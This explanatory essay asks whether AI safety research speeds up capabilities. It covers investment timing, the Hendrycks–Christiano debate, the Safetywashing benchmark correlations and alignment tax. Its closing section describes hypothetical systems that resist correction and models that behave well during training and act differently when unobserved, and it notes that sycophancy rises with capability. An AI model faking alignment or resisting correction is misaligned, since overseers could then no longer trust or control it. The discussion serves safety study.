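How far $10 billion moves AI forward depends on how much the industry already spends and how fast that spending grows. Suppose AI spending is I this year and grows by a factor of G every year. A successful product adds D this year and raises spending in every later year by the same proportion. Spending then reaches each future level earlier by:

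time gained in years = ln(1 + D/I) ÷ ln(G)

The formula gives the time ordinary growth would take to produce the same increase. If I is $100 billion, an extra $10 billion is a 10% rise. Spending that grows by a factor of 1.77 a year rises by 10% in about two months anyway, so the extra money puts spending about two months ahead of where it would have been. The table also shows the result for a slower growth rate, chosen here for illustration.

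| Yearly spending before the addition | Time gained if spending grows 1.77-fold a year | Time gained if it grows 1.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 117 days | 254 days |
| $100 billion | 61 days | 133 days |
| $200 billion | 31 days | 68 days |
| $500 billion | 13 days | 28 days |
| $725 billion | 9 days | 19 days |

The last row is close to what the four big companies plan to spend in 2026. Their spending has recently grown faster than 1.77-fold, which would make the gain slightly smaller. The same $10 billion therefore moves spending forward much less now than it did when ChatGPT appeared.

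Nobody in the exchange had a measured baseline for 2023. The critic guessed that the world invested between $200 billion and $500 billion in AI that year, including start-ups, governments and the internal budgets of large companies. Another commenter thought this far too high and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies. He calculated that a company spending $50 billion would have to employ about 55,000 people on AI.

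Fitzgerald's figures imply that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $250 billion on long-lived assets of every kind in 2024, after a year of rapid growth. Their spending on AI infrastructure in 2023 must have been well below that. A baseline of $50 billion to $200 billion therefore seems more plausible than $500 billion, although this rough check leaves out salaries and smaller companies. That range gives a gain of one to four months at the faster growth rate, provided that the extra $10 billion is the same kind of spending as the baseline.

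These figures probably overestimate how much sooner powerful AI will arrive. The formula assumes that the $10 billion would otherwise never have gone to AI and that the increase lasts. If investors merely spent the money a year early, the later path would hardly change. Progress also depends on research, experience and chip design, which take time even when money is plentiful. However, money that goes directly into frontier models may matter more than the average dollar of AI investment.

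Once the researcher and the critic used the same baseline, their estimates were closer than they had first seemed. They agreed that $10 billion might be a rise of 2% to 5%. The researcher estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought very powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the new money would go more directly towards such systems. He worried more that the number of companies joining the race could make regulation harder, which the formula does not measure.

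### The overhang argument

The researcher also argued that slowing progress now may make it faster later by creating an overhang, a store of unused potential such as idle chips or techniques that nobody has applied. If developers had avoided RLHF, the public would have underestimated language models for longer. Someone would eventually have discovered their usefulness, and investment and abilities might then have risen more abruptly. Companies would also have had more room to increase spending quickly, since going from $1 billion training runs to $10 billion ones is easier than going from $10 billion to $100 billion.

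The value of a delay therefore depends on when it happens. In the researcher's view, most useful safety work will take place when AI systems are close to being dangerous, because people can then study the failures that matter. As an illustration, he supposed that speeding AI up by one year now would bring the final danger forward by only half a year. If a year close to the danger is worth twice as much for safety as a year now, the two effects cancel out:

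- Losing one year now costs 1 unit of safety work.
- Gaining half a year later, at double value, adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit.

If people recovered only a fifth of a year, the gain would be 0.4 and the speed-up would do harm. The researcher thought faster progress had probably gone from beneficial to harmful overall around the time of GPT-3, but that the overhang effect made the harm smaller than it appeared.

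Opponents replied that using up an overhang is the same as advancing capabilities. Their example was chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step. They believed that a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text-based game, knew about the technique years before the laboratories did, and that the laboratories' late discovery slowed progress. Defenders answered that the laboratories had discussed the idea many times, and that it spread when models became good enough to benefit from it. If so, keeping quiet about it would have gained very little time.

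Opponents also argued that a small push early in a period of exponential growth has much larger effects later. This is true of the amount of capability, but not of how soon milestones arrive. If a push moves an exponential curve to where it would have been in a month, every later milestone arrives one month early, whether it was two years away or ten. The spending formula works the same way. A larger effect on timing requires a growth rate that rises as AI improves.

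A better objection is that closing an overhang is safe only if somebody would very likely have closed it soon anyway, and if closing it early doesn't lead people to invest more or discover further techniques. ChatGPT met the first condition better than the second. It may have revealed an overhang, but it also drew new companies and a great deal of money into the field. Opponents also warned that safety researchers' contributions could add up if each researcher dismissed their own as small.

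The financial part of the argument is weaker now than in 2023. The four largest infrastructure companies had plenty of spare cash then and could quickly have moved it into AI. They now spend almost everything their operations earn, which leaves less unused money to fund further growth, although slowing their investment could let them rebuild that reserve.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Models can also lead to stronger successors without earning money first, by helping researchers write code, run experiments and find better training methods. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that this is the core of the company's business plan, and that the company will lose to rivals if it does not succeed.

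Cunningham and colleagues model this as a loop. A better algorithm reaches the same level of capability with less training compute, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute gets a more capable model. That model helps researchers find the next improvement. The question is whether each turn of the loop is strong enough to make progress speed up even if the number of researchers and the amount of training compute stay the same. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in their main model it occurs if:

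return to research × a × b > 1

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Each has roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1.
- a is the proportional rise in research effort that comes from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- b is the number of points gained for a given proportional improvement in algorithms, on a logarithmic scale. They estimate it at 6.5, assuming that better algorithms help as much as extra training compute.

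The threshold for a is therefore 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. The condition would hold if replacing Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 made research at Anthropic about 15% more productive.

Anthropic surveyed its technical staff, who estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose effect on productivity had been close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think even this figure is very likely too high, because staff tend to overestimate their gains and human labour is only one input to research.

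Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. Over the same 16 points, that is roughly 2% to 4% per point, which is only a small gain. The survey is independent of the AI companies, but it still relies on people's impressions of their own work, and such impressions proved wrong in METR's trial with experienced developers.

The companies' other figures suggest growing use, but they do not measure discoveries. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reports that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. However, the studies of software companies showed that code can increase greatly without a similar rise in finished products. Anthropic also ran a test closer to research itself, using decisions that its researchers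 had faced, and found that Claude Mythos Preview chose better than the humans 64% of the time. Anthropic designed and ran this test itself, so an independent one would be stronger evidence.

The gain per point may also have risen recently above the 9% average. If the entire fourfold gain had come during the last 8 of the 16 points, it would average 19% per point over those 8, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

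Their calculation also leaves out money, because they expect the economic loops to be slower. In the fuller version of the model, the contributions of research and money are added together, so the two could make acceleration self-sustaining even if neither could alone. At 9% per point, the research loop contributes about 0.56 of the 1 required. Revenue and investment would have to supply the other 0.44 by paying for more compute and data, and nobody has yet estimated how much they contribute.

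Several bottlenecks could weaken the research loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. An AI that proposes ten times as many ideas may therefore have to wait for the chips to test them. The gains from some improvements are also limited. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute in training, and AI makes one of them ten times more efficient. Training would still need 55% as much compute as before, and it would need half as much even if the improved process needed no compute at all.

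The gains from better algorithms may also depend on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many past improvements helped most at large scale. In the extreme case, extra algorithmic progress brings no gain until the developer has more compute. The research loop would then stall unless the developer had the money to keep building data centres.

But the loop does not require models to become more useful to ordinary customers. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. AI may improve fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making code run faster, while still struggling to design a bathroom or handle a client's vague request. A company could then build much stronger systems for AI research while its revenue and its customers' productivity barely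 changed.

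## The rule that safety research should not raise general capabilities

If revenue from useful products funds stronger models, and stronger models help build their successors, safety researchers can bring dangerous AI closer without meaning to. As a safeguard, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes a rule for choosing projects, under which researchers should show that their work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, and preferably that it hardly affects general capabilities at all. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential.

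They use "general capabilities" to mean things like accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and making a series of decisions in typical environments. This covers a much narrower range of environments than Legg and Hutter's measure.

Hendrycks and Mazeika think general capabilities can both help and harm safety. A more intelligent model may avoid more accidents, but it can also do more damage if somebody misuses it or loses control of it. They compare this with people, who can be knowledgeable and quick-witted without being honest or kind. They therefore do not want researchers to count a rise in general capabilities as a gain in safety.

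### The ratio and the stricter advice

Work on capabilities often improves safety as a side effect. Pretraining, for example, makes models more accurate and better at several safety tasks. Conversely, training a model on users' preferences may look like safety work, but it can also make the model smarter because users prefer smarter models. A higher score on a safety test therefore does not show that a project improved safety more than ordinary progress would have.

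Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs that differ from what a model was trained on, so that a person can check them. Ordinary image classifiers that label photographs more accurately are usually better at it. Researchers score a detector by how often it rates a random unusual image as stranger than a random normal one, so guessing scores 50%. If the trend held, a classifier that never mislabelled a photograph would still score only about 88%. Some methods detect anomalies better than the trend predicts for their accuracy, and these count as clear safety progress.

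They recommend improving the "safety-capabilities ratio", but the phrase works better as a figure of speech than as a formula, because the zero point of a capability scale is a convention, as with Epoch's index. Suppose a model's safety score rises from 40 to 50 while its capability score rises from 80 to 100. The ratio stays at 0.5. If the testers had added 100 points to every capability score, the ratio would rise from 0.22 to 0.25 without any change to the models. Asking whether a method beats the trend avoids this problem.

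Hendrycks and Mazeika's stricter advice is to avoid general capability externalities altogether. This does not require researchers to make models less capable, and developers would be unlikely to adopt a method that did. Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study certain long-term dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that researchers can work on many neglected safety problems without advancing capabilities, and that the rest of the field will produce more capable models anyway. They also doubt that a well-meaning company should race ahead of its competitors, because they think a company would be very unlikely to keep a large lead reliably.

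### The questionnaire for authors

Hendrycks and Mazeika provide a questionnaire called an X-Risk Sheet to help authors apply these ideas. Authors describe how their work might reduce existential risk and how it might hasten "general capabilities or the onset of x-risks". They also tick a box if the work helps with any of 19 listed goals or "similar capabilities". The table sorts these goals by the sense of "capabilities" each fits best. This sorting is an interpretation, not part of the questionnaire.

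| Closest sense | Entries in the list |
|---|---|
| Optimisation power | planning, optimization, sequential decision making, open-ended goals, recursive self-improvement |
| Usefulness | executing clear instructions, helpfulness, informativeness, efficiency |
| Both, or unclear | general prediction, classification, state estimation, scalability, generation, data compression, reasoning, researching, (self-)supervised learning, models accessing the Internet |

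"Optimization" is ambiguous, because machine learning researchers also use the word for the procedures that adjust a network during training. But the list clearly covers both senses of "capabilities". Researchers who made a model follow instructions better, without helping it plan, would tick the same box as researchers who developed a better planning algorithm. A reader who saw only the tick could not tell which kind of capability had improved.

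Another item covers whether an approach trades off strongly against "raw intelligence, other general capabilities, or economic utility". The separate mention of economic utility suggests that Hendrycks and Mazeika do not regard economic value as the same thing as general capabilities. But the item is about competitive pressure, so it covers only methods that *reduce* economic utility and that companies might therefore avoid. There is no box for methods that increase it. Authors could mention the investment effect when they describe how their work might hasten existential risk, but nothing prompts them to.

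The completed examples show that the answers on a sheet depend heavily on judgement. One example covers adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs deliberately altered to fool it. According to the sheet, this method lowers accuracy on ordinary images, but other research has used it to improve language models. The capabilities box is empty because that improvement was a one-off with little room for more and was not part of the work under review.

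Another example covers Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text-based games that test whether AI agents behave morally. Its creators made the language model GPT-2 run more efficiently to finish their experiments in a reasonable time. They concede that this contributed to general capabilities research, and "efficiency" is on the list, but they left the box empty because other tools already gave similar speed-ups. Both decisions seem reasonable, and they show that even the people who proposed the rule consider how large an externality is and whether it would have happened anyway.

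### Christiano's objections and Hendrycks's replies

In January 2023 a LessWrong user posted *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. In the interview Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to treating capabilities and alignment as separate directions and said "they're almost the same thing". In the comments, Hendrycks had a long exchange with Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher who defended his own work on RLHF that month.

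Christiano disagreed with Altman about his own main concern, AI systems that "try" to cause harm. He argued that what matters is how safe systems are once they reach a given level of capability, and that reaching that level sooner does not help because the weaker systems were never going to kill everyone. But he agreed that much safety work also makes AI more useful, and thought that avoiding such work would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety for small delays.

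Hendrycks answered that many safety topics do not raise general capabilities. His examples included most work on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model), transparency, honesty, anomaly detection and the detection of trojans (harmful behaviours hidden in a model until a secret trigger sets them off). He accepted the ratio as the goal but thought it was a poor guide to everyday decisions, because competition and the rewards for building superhuman models make it easy for researchers to convince themselves that an advance is worth it. A rule of minimal externalities leaves less room for such reasoning.

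Christiano replied that several of these topics have large effects on products. Many companies cannot use machine learning because it is unreliable, so work that makes real systems more robust also makes them more valuable. Confident false statements are another major obstacle, so he thought honesty research could matter a lot commercially. He suspected that people were using "capabilities" to mean anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term, a definition he found very vague.

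Hendrycks said that he did not equate general capabilities with value. In computer vision, he took accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as the main measure of general capability because it predicts performance on many other tasks. Work on adversarial robustness lowers that accuracy. He said that if robustness work ever became the best way to raise accuracy, capabilities researchers would flood into the field and safety researchers should move to something else. Whether a topic counted as safety research could then change from one year to the next, depending on the latest results.

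Hendrycks and Christiano could both be right about the same technique. In the earlier net-value model, a system with a 95% success rate earned $60 per task when each failure cost $400. Suppose failures are that expensive because attackers can choose when to trick the system. More robust training might lower the success rate to 93% but cut the average loss from a failure to $100. With the other figures unchanged, the firm would on average earn $93 per task from successes, lose $7 from failures and pay $15 in costs, leaving $71. The system would be less accurate, as Hendrycks expected, but more valuable, as Christiano expected.

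Hendrycks also divided truthfulness into three parts. Accuracy means having correct beliefs, calibration means reporting them with appropriate confidence, and honesty means reporting the beliefs one actually has. A model that sincerely reports a false belief is honest but inaccurate. Hendrycks counted accuracy as a capability goal, and calibration and honesty as safety goals. This is a sensible way to separate safety from general capabilities, but not from usefulness, since good calibration, for example, also makes a model more useful to customers.

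To explain what he meant by general capabilities, Hendrycks repeated the list from the questionnaire and described its entries as very general abilities that improve intelligence. The list includes "helpfulness" and "executing clear instructions", so his definition overlapped with usefulness more than his reply suggested.

He granted that safety has commercial value and could therefore hasten dangerous AI, but he thought this effect was very small compared with the effect of direct work on capabilities. He also thought that objecting to every such effect would rule out too much, because even public discussion of existential risk may attract investment to AI. Yet his main example of harm from alignment research was InstructGPT, which he blamed for bringing ChatGPT about much earlier and sending billions of dollars into AI. That harm came largely through investment, which is hard to reconcile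 with his view that commercial effects are minor.

Christiano attributed much of the excitement to ChatGPT's open release, noting that Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant earlier and used it for research without attracting much attention. He thought critics should object to companies deliberately generating hype, not to safety research that makes a product more viable.

### Weighing safety against acceleration

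In place of a ratio or a ban, Christiano proposed subtracting the cost of acceleration from the benefit to safety:

value of a project = safety progress − X × acceleration

Christiano compared a project that yields 1 unit of safety progress and no capabilities with another that yields 10 units of safety progress and 1 of capabilities. If 1 unit of capabilities brings 1 unit of acceleration, and one would give up X units of safety progress to avoid that acceleration, the first project is worth 1 and the second is worth 10 − X. The second is better as long as X is below 9. The strict rule favours the first project whatever the value of X. So does a literal ratio of safety to capabilities, because dividing any amount of safety by zero gives an infinitely good result.

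Someone who thinks X is 20 would still reject the second project. Christiano complained that he had not seen reasonable rough calculations to support such a high figure. The formula shows what people would have to estimate to settle the dispute.

Judging research by whether it accelerates dangerous AI makes the meaning of "capabilities" less important. Acceleration covers every way a project could bring dangerous AI closer, whether by making a model plan better or by making a product sell better. But nobody can measure acceleration directly, whereas a researcher can easily check a model's accuracy on ImageNet. Hendrycks gave this as one reason for his narrower focus on general capabilities, saying that effects on them are measurable and that they are a dominant factor in AI development.

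The two disagreed less about whether safety researchers should build larger models early to study their dangers. Christiano had more sympathy for caution here, because such projects aim directly at higher capabilities and much of the safety research could wait until others had built the models. By contrast, he argued, avoiding externalities indefinitely would mean that some easy and valuable safety work never gets done.

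### How much safety researchers add to the pace

Christiano also estimated that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Even an extra 10% of people working on capabilities would probably speed it up by only about 3%, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work and progress also depends on computing power. He called this a rough argument and said the facts of any particular case should override it.

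Over a decade, a 1% speed-up would make a given level of AI arrive about five weeks sooner, and a 3% speed-up about three and a half months sooner. On these figures, safety researchers contribute less than a third as much to the pace of AI as the same number of capabilities researchers. That seems plausible if their contributions are accidental and their ideas are of ordinary value.

One commenter questioned whether people concerned about AI safety have ordinary ideas. He argued that they are unusually good at imagining advanced AI and at looking for more interesting designs instead of just making networks larger. His main example was Christiano's own early work on human feedback. He expected interpretability to become another, and pointed to a new model design that he thought it had helped inspire. Hendrycks, by contrast, could not name a leading model that interpretability research had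 made more accurate.

Christiano agreed that safety researchers have many interesting ideas but thought most of them make little difference to AI progress. In his view, the field has consistently overvalued clever ideas and undervalued spending more money to train larger networks. If safety-minded people sped up AI, he thought, they did so almost entirely by correcting that mistake sooner, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3. But the people who trained GPT-3 meant to advance capabilities, so he did not count it as a side effect of safety research. GPT-3 therefore supports a rule against deliberately building stronger models better than it supports a rule against safety research that incidentally raises capabilities.

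*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, another forum post, disputes Christiano's claim that incidental progress from safety research is a small part of total progress. It argues that markets exploit good ideas quickly only when well-informed people compete hard to find them. Before ChatGPT, few machine learning researchers worked at the cutting edge and they faced little commercial pressure, so even a fairly obvious technique could have gone unused for some time. This is a reasonable point about the years before 2023, but it has less force now that companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI and search intensively for ways to improve their models.

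### Measuring the overlap between safety and capability tests

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses test scores, rather than argument, to judge how much a range of safety benchmarks overlap with general capabilities. The title is their term for presenting a gain in capabilities as progress on safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika are among the co-authors, so the study develops their earlier proposal and is not an independent check on it.

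The method has three steps:

1. Test 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, common sense and reasoning. Rescale the results so that every benchmark has the same average and the same spread.
2. Find the weighted combination of the 12 results on which the models differ most, known as the first principal component. A model's value on this combination is its capability score.
3. Rank the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculate how closely the two rankings agree.

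The capability score is therefore a weighted sum:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a model's rescaled result on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. The resulting score captured 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. The scores that Ren and colleagues list range from −7.56, for a model with half a billion parameters, to 4.85, for Mixtral 8x22B.

For the last step they used Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, it is:

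correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. The correlation ranges from −100% for opposite rankings to 100% for identical ones.

Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the average correlation between capability benchmarks was 67.5%, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance tests, correlate at 81.5%. A higher safety score always means a safer result in this table:

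| Safety benchmark | What a high score reflects | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Good replies in conversation, as judged by an AI | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Correct answers to graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
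| Chatbot Arena | Replies that users prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Similar decisions for people of different groups | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Fewer stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Not filling gaps in a story with stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Less harmful behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

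QuALITY and GPQA count as safety benchmarks because researchers use them to study scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully judge. The high correlations suggest that these benchmarks mostly measure how well a model answers questions.

The negative figures mean that more capable models behaved worse. Sycophancy increased markedly with capability, so greater capability will not fix it by default. Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that scores on tests of moral *knowledge* rise with capability, while scores on tests of how a model tends to *behave* may not. But they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring each benchmark's correlation with capability.

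Small changes in a test can greatly change the correlation. BBQ also has questions where the story contains the information needed to answer, so the model only has to read it correctly. On these questions the correlation was 76.8%. The BBQ paper presents them as a comparison for the ambiguous questions, but Google DeepMind has reported results on them as a measure of safety.

In chat models, the correlation between calibration and accuracy depended on how calibration was measured. It was only 20.1% for root mean square calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right, but 95.5% for the Brier score. The Brier score averages the squared gap between confidence and the actual outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and is right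 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.24 and the second 0.09, where lower is better, so the second looks better calibrated only because it is more accurate.

Ren and colleagues point out that the Brier score may still isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model. Other benchmarks may work the same way. TruthfulQA correlates strongly with capability across models, but RLHF raised GPT-4's TruthfulQA score considerably while its average exam score stayed almost the same. A high correlation across models therefore does not show that a technique that improves a benchmark score also raised capabilities. Researchers have to test the same model before and after applying the technique to find that out, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended in 2022.

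The sample is also small, at 26 models. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 80% for Chatbot Arena's correlation and −6% to 64% for Discrim-Eval's. Both intervals include the 40% threshold, and the true uncertainty is probably greater because several of the models come from the same families. The evidence is much firmer for the benchmarks at the top of the table. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations may differ for current systems.

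### Effects that a capability score cannot detect

A capability score can change only if at least one of its 12 benchmark results changes. The automatic checks in the net-value model made the system far more valuable, but its answers stayed the same, so its capability score would not have changed. A lower price or an interface that makes mistakes easier to spot would also make the system more valuable without changing its score.

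The benchmarks can also miss changes to the model itself. They mostly consist of questions with known answers, like the exams on which RLHF barely changed GPT-4's average score when the prompts included worked examples. Comparing benchmark scores before and after would probably show little or no externality from InstructGPT, the project that Hendrycks blamed for bringing billions of dollars into AI. The questionnaire would identify the externality, because its list includes "executing clear instructions" and "helpfulness".

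Ren and colleagues included two measures of what people want from a chatbot, Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, but treated them as alignment benchmarks and left them out of the capability score. They mention an argument that such tests mainly measure "business alignment", meaning how well a system satisfies customers' preferences about tasks such as summarising or completing code. If so, these tests come closer to measuring usefulness than the 12 capability benchmarks do. Their strong correlation with the capability score shows that smarter models tend to please users more, but not that every method of pleasing users makes a model smarter.

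The score can also miss gains in optimisation power, because none of the 12 benchmarks requires a model to pursue a goal over many steps in a changing environment. A method that helped a model notice its mistakes and keep working for hours might increase its optimisation power considerably while barely changing its answers to short questions.

Researchers could add tests of long tasks to cover that gap. But if they added a measure of usefulness, progress on robustness and calibration would count as a capability externality, because customers want systems that resist attacks and admit uncertainty. A strict ban on externalities would then rule out much of the research that Hendrycks recommends.

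## Whether safety work slows AI or speeds it up

People who think that safety work does harm often reason roughly as follows:

1. Safety work makes AI more useful.
2. Anything that makes AI more useful advances capabilities.
3. Advancing capabilities brings dangerous systems nearer.
4. Safety work therefore brings dangerous systems nearer.

The conclusion follows only if "capabilities" means the same thing in steps 2 and 3. Step 2 is true by definition if the word means usefulness, but step 3 is plausible if it means optimisation power, since a system that can hardly steer events cannot do much damage on its own. Philosophers call this change of meaning equivocation.

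The argument still fails if "capabilities" has the same meaning in every step. If the word means usefulness, step 3 is the claim that every gain in usefulness brings dangerous systems nearer. But a code editor that highlights the lines an AI has changed saves users time without making any AI better at planning. If the word means optimisation power, step 2 is the claim that whatever makes AI more useful also makes it better at steering outcomes. The automatic checks in the net-value model are a counterexample, because they made the system far more valuable without changing how it worked.

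Step 1 is also too broad. Training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons makes it less useful to the people who ask, and sometimes to chemistry students who ask similar questions.

### Repairing the argument

The investment effect can supply the missing link:

1. Some safety work makes AI more useful.
2. More useful AI attracts money that would not otherwise have gone into AI.
3. Some of that money pays for systems with more optimisation power, which arrive sooner as a result.

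This version does not depend on the word "capabilities". Its conclusion is an empirical claim about size, and it could be true even if safety work brought powerful systems forward by only an hour. On the earlier figures, an extra $10 billion moves AI spending forward by about nine days in 2026. But only part of such a sum is due to safety work, and some of that part would have arrived anyway. If each of these reductions halves the amount, safety work moves spending forward by about two days.

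Some techniques also raise optimisation power directly. Training that makes a model more reliable at each step helps it finish long plans, even without more investment. Step 2 of the original argument may therefore be true in the sense of "capabilities" that step 3 requires, but one has to show this for each technique.

Safety work may do more good than harm even if it speeds up AI a lot. A technique that brings powerful systems a month closer may still be worthwhile if it makes a catastrophe much less likely. Christiano's formula allows for this by subtracting the harm of acceleration from the benefit to safety.

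### The opposite argument

Others fear or hope that safety work slows AI. Some policymakers and investors associate it with paperwork, delays and lost market share, while people who want more time before powerful AI arrives might welcome the delays. Both groups reason that safety work makes AI less capable, and that less capable AI means slower progress towards powerful systems.

The meaning of "capabilities" can change here too, because much of the evidence that safety work makes AI "less capable" concerns usefulness. Users often complain that chatbots refuse requests. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra with classifiers, programs that can stop it if it may be doing something unauthorised. According to Fast Company Middle East, the company said these checks can also pause legitimate work. The pauses make the tool less useful to customers, but the model plans as well as it did before, and its developer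 can still build on it.

This argument also requires safety work to increase investment. If safety work makes a product less useful, the product may earn less and attract less investment. Safety work can also take chips and staff away from developing stronger models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system needs extra computing power equal to about 20% of the inference (the computing a model does when it runs) that it monitors.

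At most, the 20% would apply to all of a developer's research computing, and the developer would need 1.2 times as many chips to do the same research. If its supply of chips tripled every year, a rate chosen for illustration, getting that many would take an extra ln(1.2) ÷ ln(3) = 0.17 years, or about two months. Research would stay about two months behind where it would otherwise have been, without falling further behind each year.

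### Three meanings of "alignment tax"

The usual name for such costs is the alignment tax, meaning what a developer loses in performance, money or time by making a system aligned. The tax is negative if alignment brings a gain. In forum debates, people use the term for at least three quantities:

- the extra cost of building a safe system rather than an unsafe one
- the cost of alignment research, including what the same money could have achieved elsewhere
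- the effect of alignment research on the usefulness of AI

A technique can make AI more useful without making safe systems cheaper relative to unsafe ones. Suppose a powerful but unsafe system would cost $10 billion to build and a safe one $14 billion. A company spends $1 billion on alignment research and finds a technique that brings in $3 billion from its existing products. But the technique also makes both systems easier to build, so the unsafe one now costs $7 billion and the safe one $12 billion. The gap has grown from $4 billion to $5 billion, which gives a reckless competitor a larger advantage.

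The size of the gap also depends on which systems one compares. One can compare the easiest safe system anyone could build with the easiest dangerous one, or ask how much harder it would be to build the designs companies are likely to choose if they had to be safe. If companies favour a design that is hard to align, the gap for that design may be large even though another design could be made safe with little extra effort.

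Alignment research can be profitable and still have an opportunity cost. If a company could earn $3 billion by spending $1 billion on alignment research, or $5 billion by spending the same amount on better training algorithms, choosing alignment would mean giving up $2 billion in revenue. A company that cares only about revenue would count that as a loss.

### The case for a negative alignment tax

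Supporters of a negative tax want to do better than a tax of zero, which people once described as the best possible case. They expect companies to keep building more powerful AI whatever safety researchers do, so they look for techniques that make a model both safer and more competent. Companies would adopt these techniques for commercial reasons, without laws or appeals to conscience. RLHF is their main example because the leading laboratories all adopted it, probably for reasons other than concern about existential risk.

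They compare alignment with solar power, which many people dismissed as a luxury until sustained investment cut its cost from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30. They do not claim that every trade-off will disappear. Suppose a developer can choose between a model that scores 60 for usefulness and 40 for safety and one that scores 50 for each. A good technique might raise the first model's scores to 70 and 50 and the second's to 60 and 60, but the developer would still have to choose between them.

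Many alignment researchers seem open to this kind of work. In a survey of more than a hundred who had received grants, most disagreed with the statement that alignment research with "some probability" of advancing capabilities should not go ahead. Most also disagreed that alignment and capabilities are mutually exclusive goals. But one critic pointed out that the statements were extreme. Someone very worried about capability externalities could reject both, since "some probability" includes one in a million.

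Whether RLHF has a negative tax depends on the measure. It made GPT-3 and GPT-4 much more useful to ordinary customers, so the tax on usefulness was negative. GPT-4's average exam score hardly changed, so the tax on that measure was close to zero. GPT-4's calibration got worse after the later training, so the tax on calibration was positive.

RLHF also combines training to answer requests with training to decline dangerous ones. Most of the gain in usefulness probably comes from the first. If a company told its labellers to reward helpfulness and ignore harm, some customers might well prefer the resulting model. RLHF as a whole can therefore make a model more useful even though the part that prevents harm reduces its usefulness.

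The same problem arises with agents that think through the consequences of an action before taking it. A developer can use this technique to check whether the action will work, whether it is ethical, or both. Checking both takes slightly longer than checking only the first, so the ethical check has a small positive tax. But the developer has already done most of the work the technique requires by making the agent competent.

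Another suggested example is process supervision, which rewards a model for each good step in its reasoning instead of only for the final answer. Supporters cite OpenAI's o1 models, released in 2024, which reasoned better than earlier models and resisted attempts to bypass their safety training about four times as well on one test. This is weak evidence for process supervision, because OpenAI did not say in its public documents whether it had used the method.

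Some supporters hope to build systems whose goals include the interests of others. Critics object that any agent does worse at one goal if it also has to serve another. Supporters reply that the two goals would not conflict if concern for others were one of the agent's own goals. That may be right for the agent, but a developer who cared only about the first goal would still get worse results on it.

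### Systems that could resist correction

A more serious objection is that RLHF has produced its gains in models that people can retrain or switch off. GPT-4 was more useful and more obedient than its base model, but nobody could have expected a thousand copies, each given seed money, to found companies, hire staff and revise their plans as the market changed. A system's goals matter far more once it can act on that scale.

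RLHF rewards behaviour that people recognise as good. A system that understood it was in training might behave well for the reward and act differently once it could get away with it. More RLHF might not help, since the labellers would still see good behaviour. Some critics conclude that RLHF makes the alignment problem worse by hiding failures that researchers would otherwise study, while also making AI more profitable. Supporters answer that RLHF is largely why current models refuse to explain how to make anthrax. Both sides could be right, because preventing misuse today is a different task from controlling a system that can resist correction.

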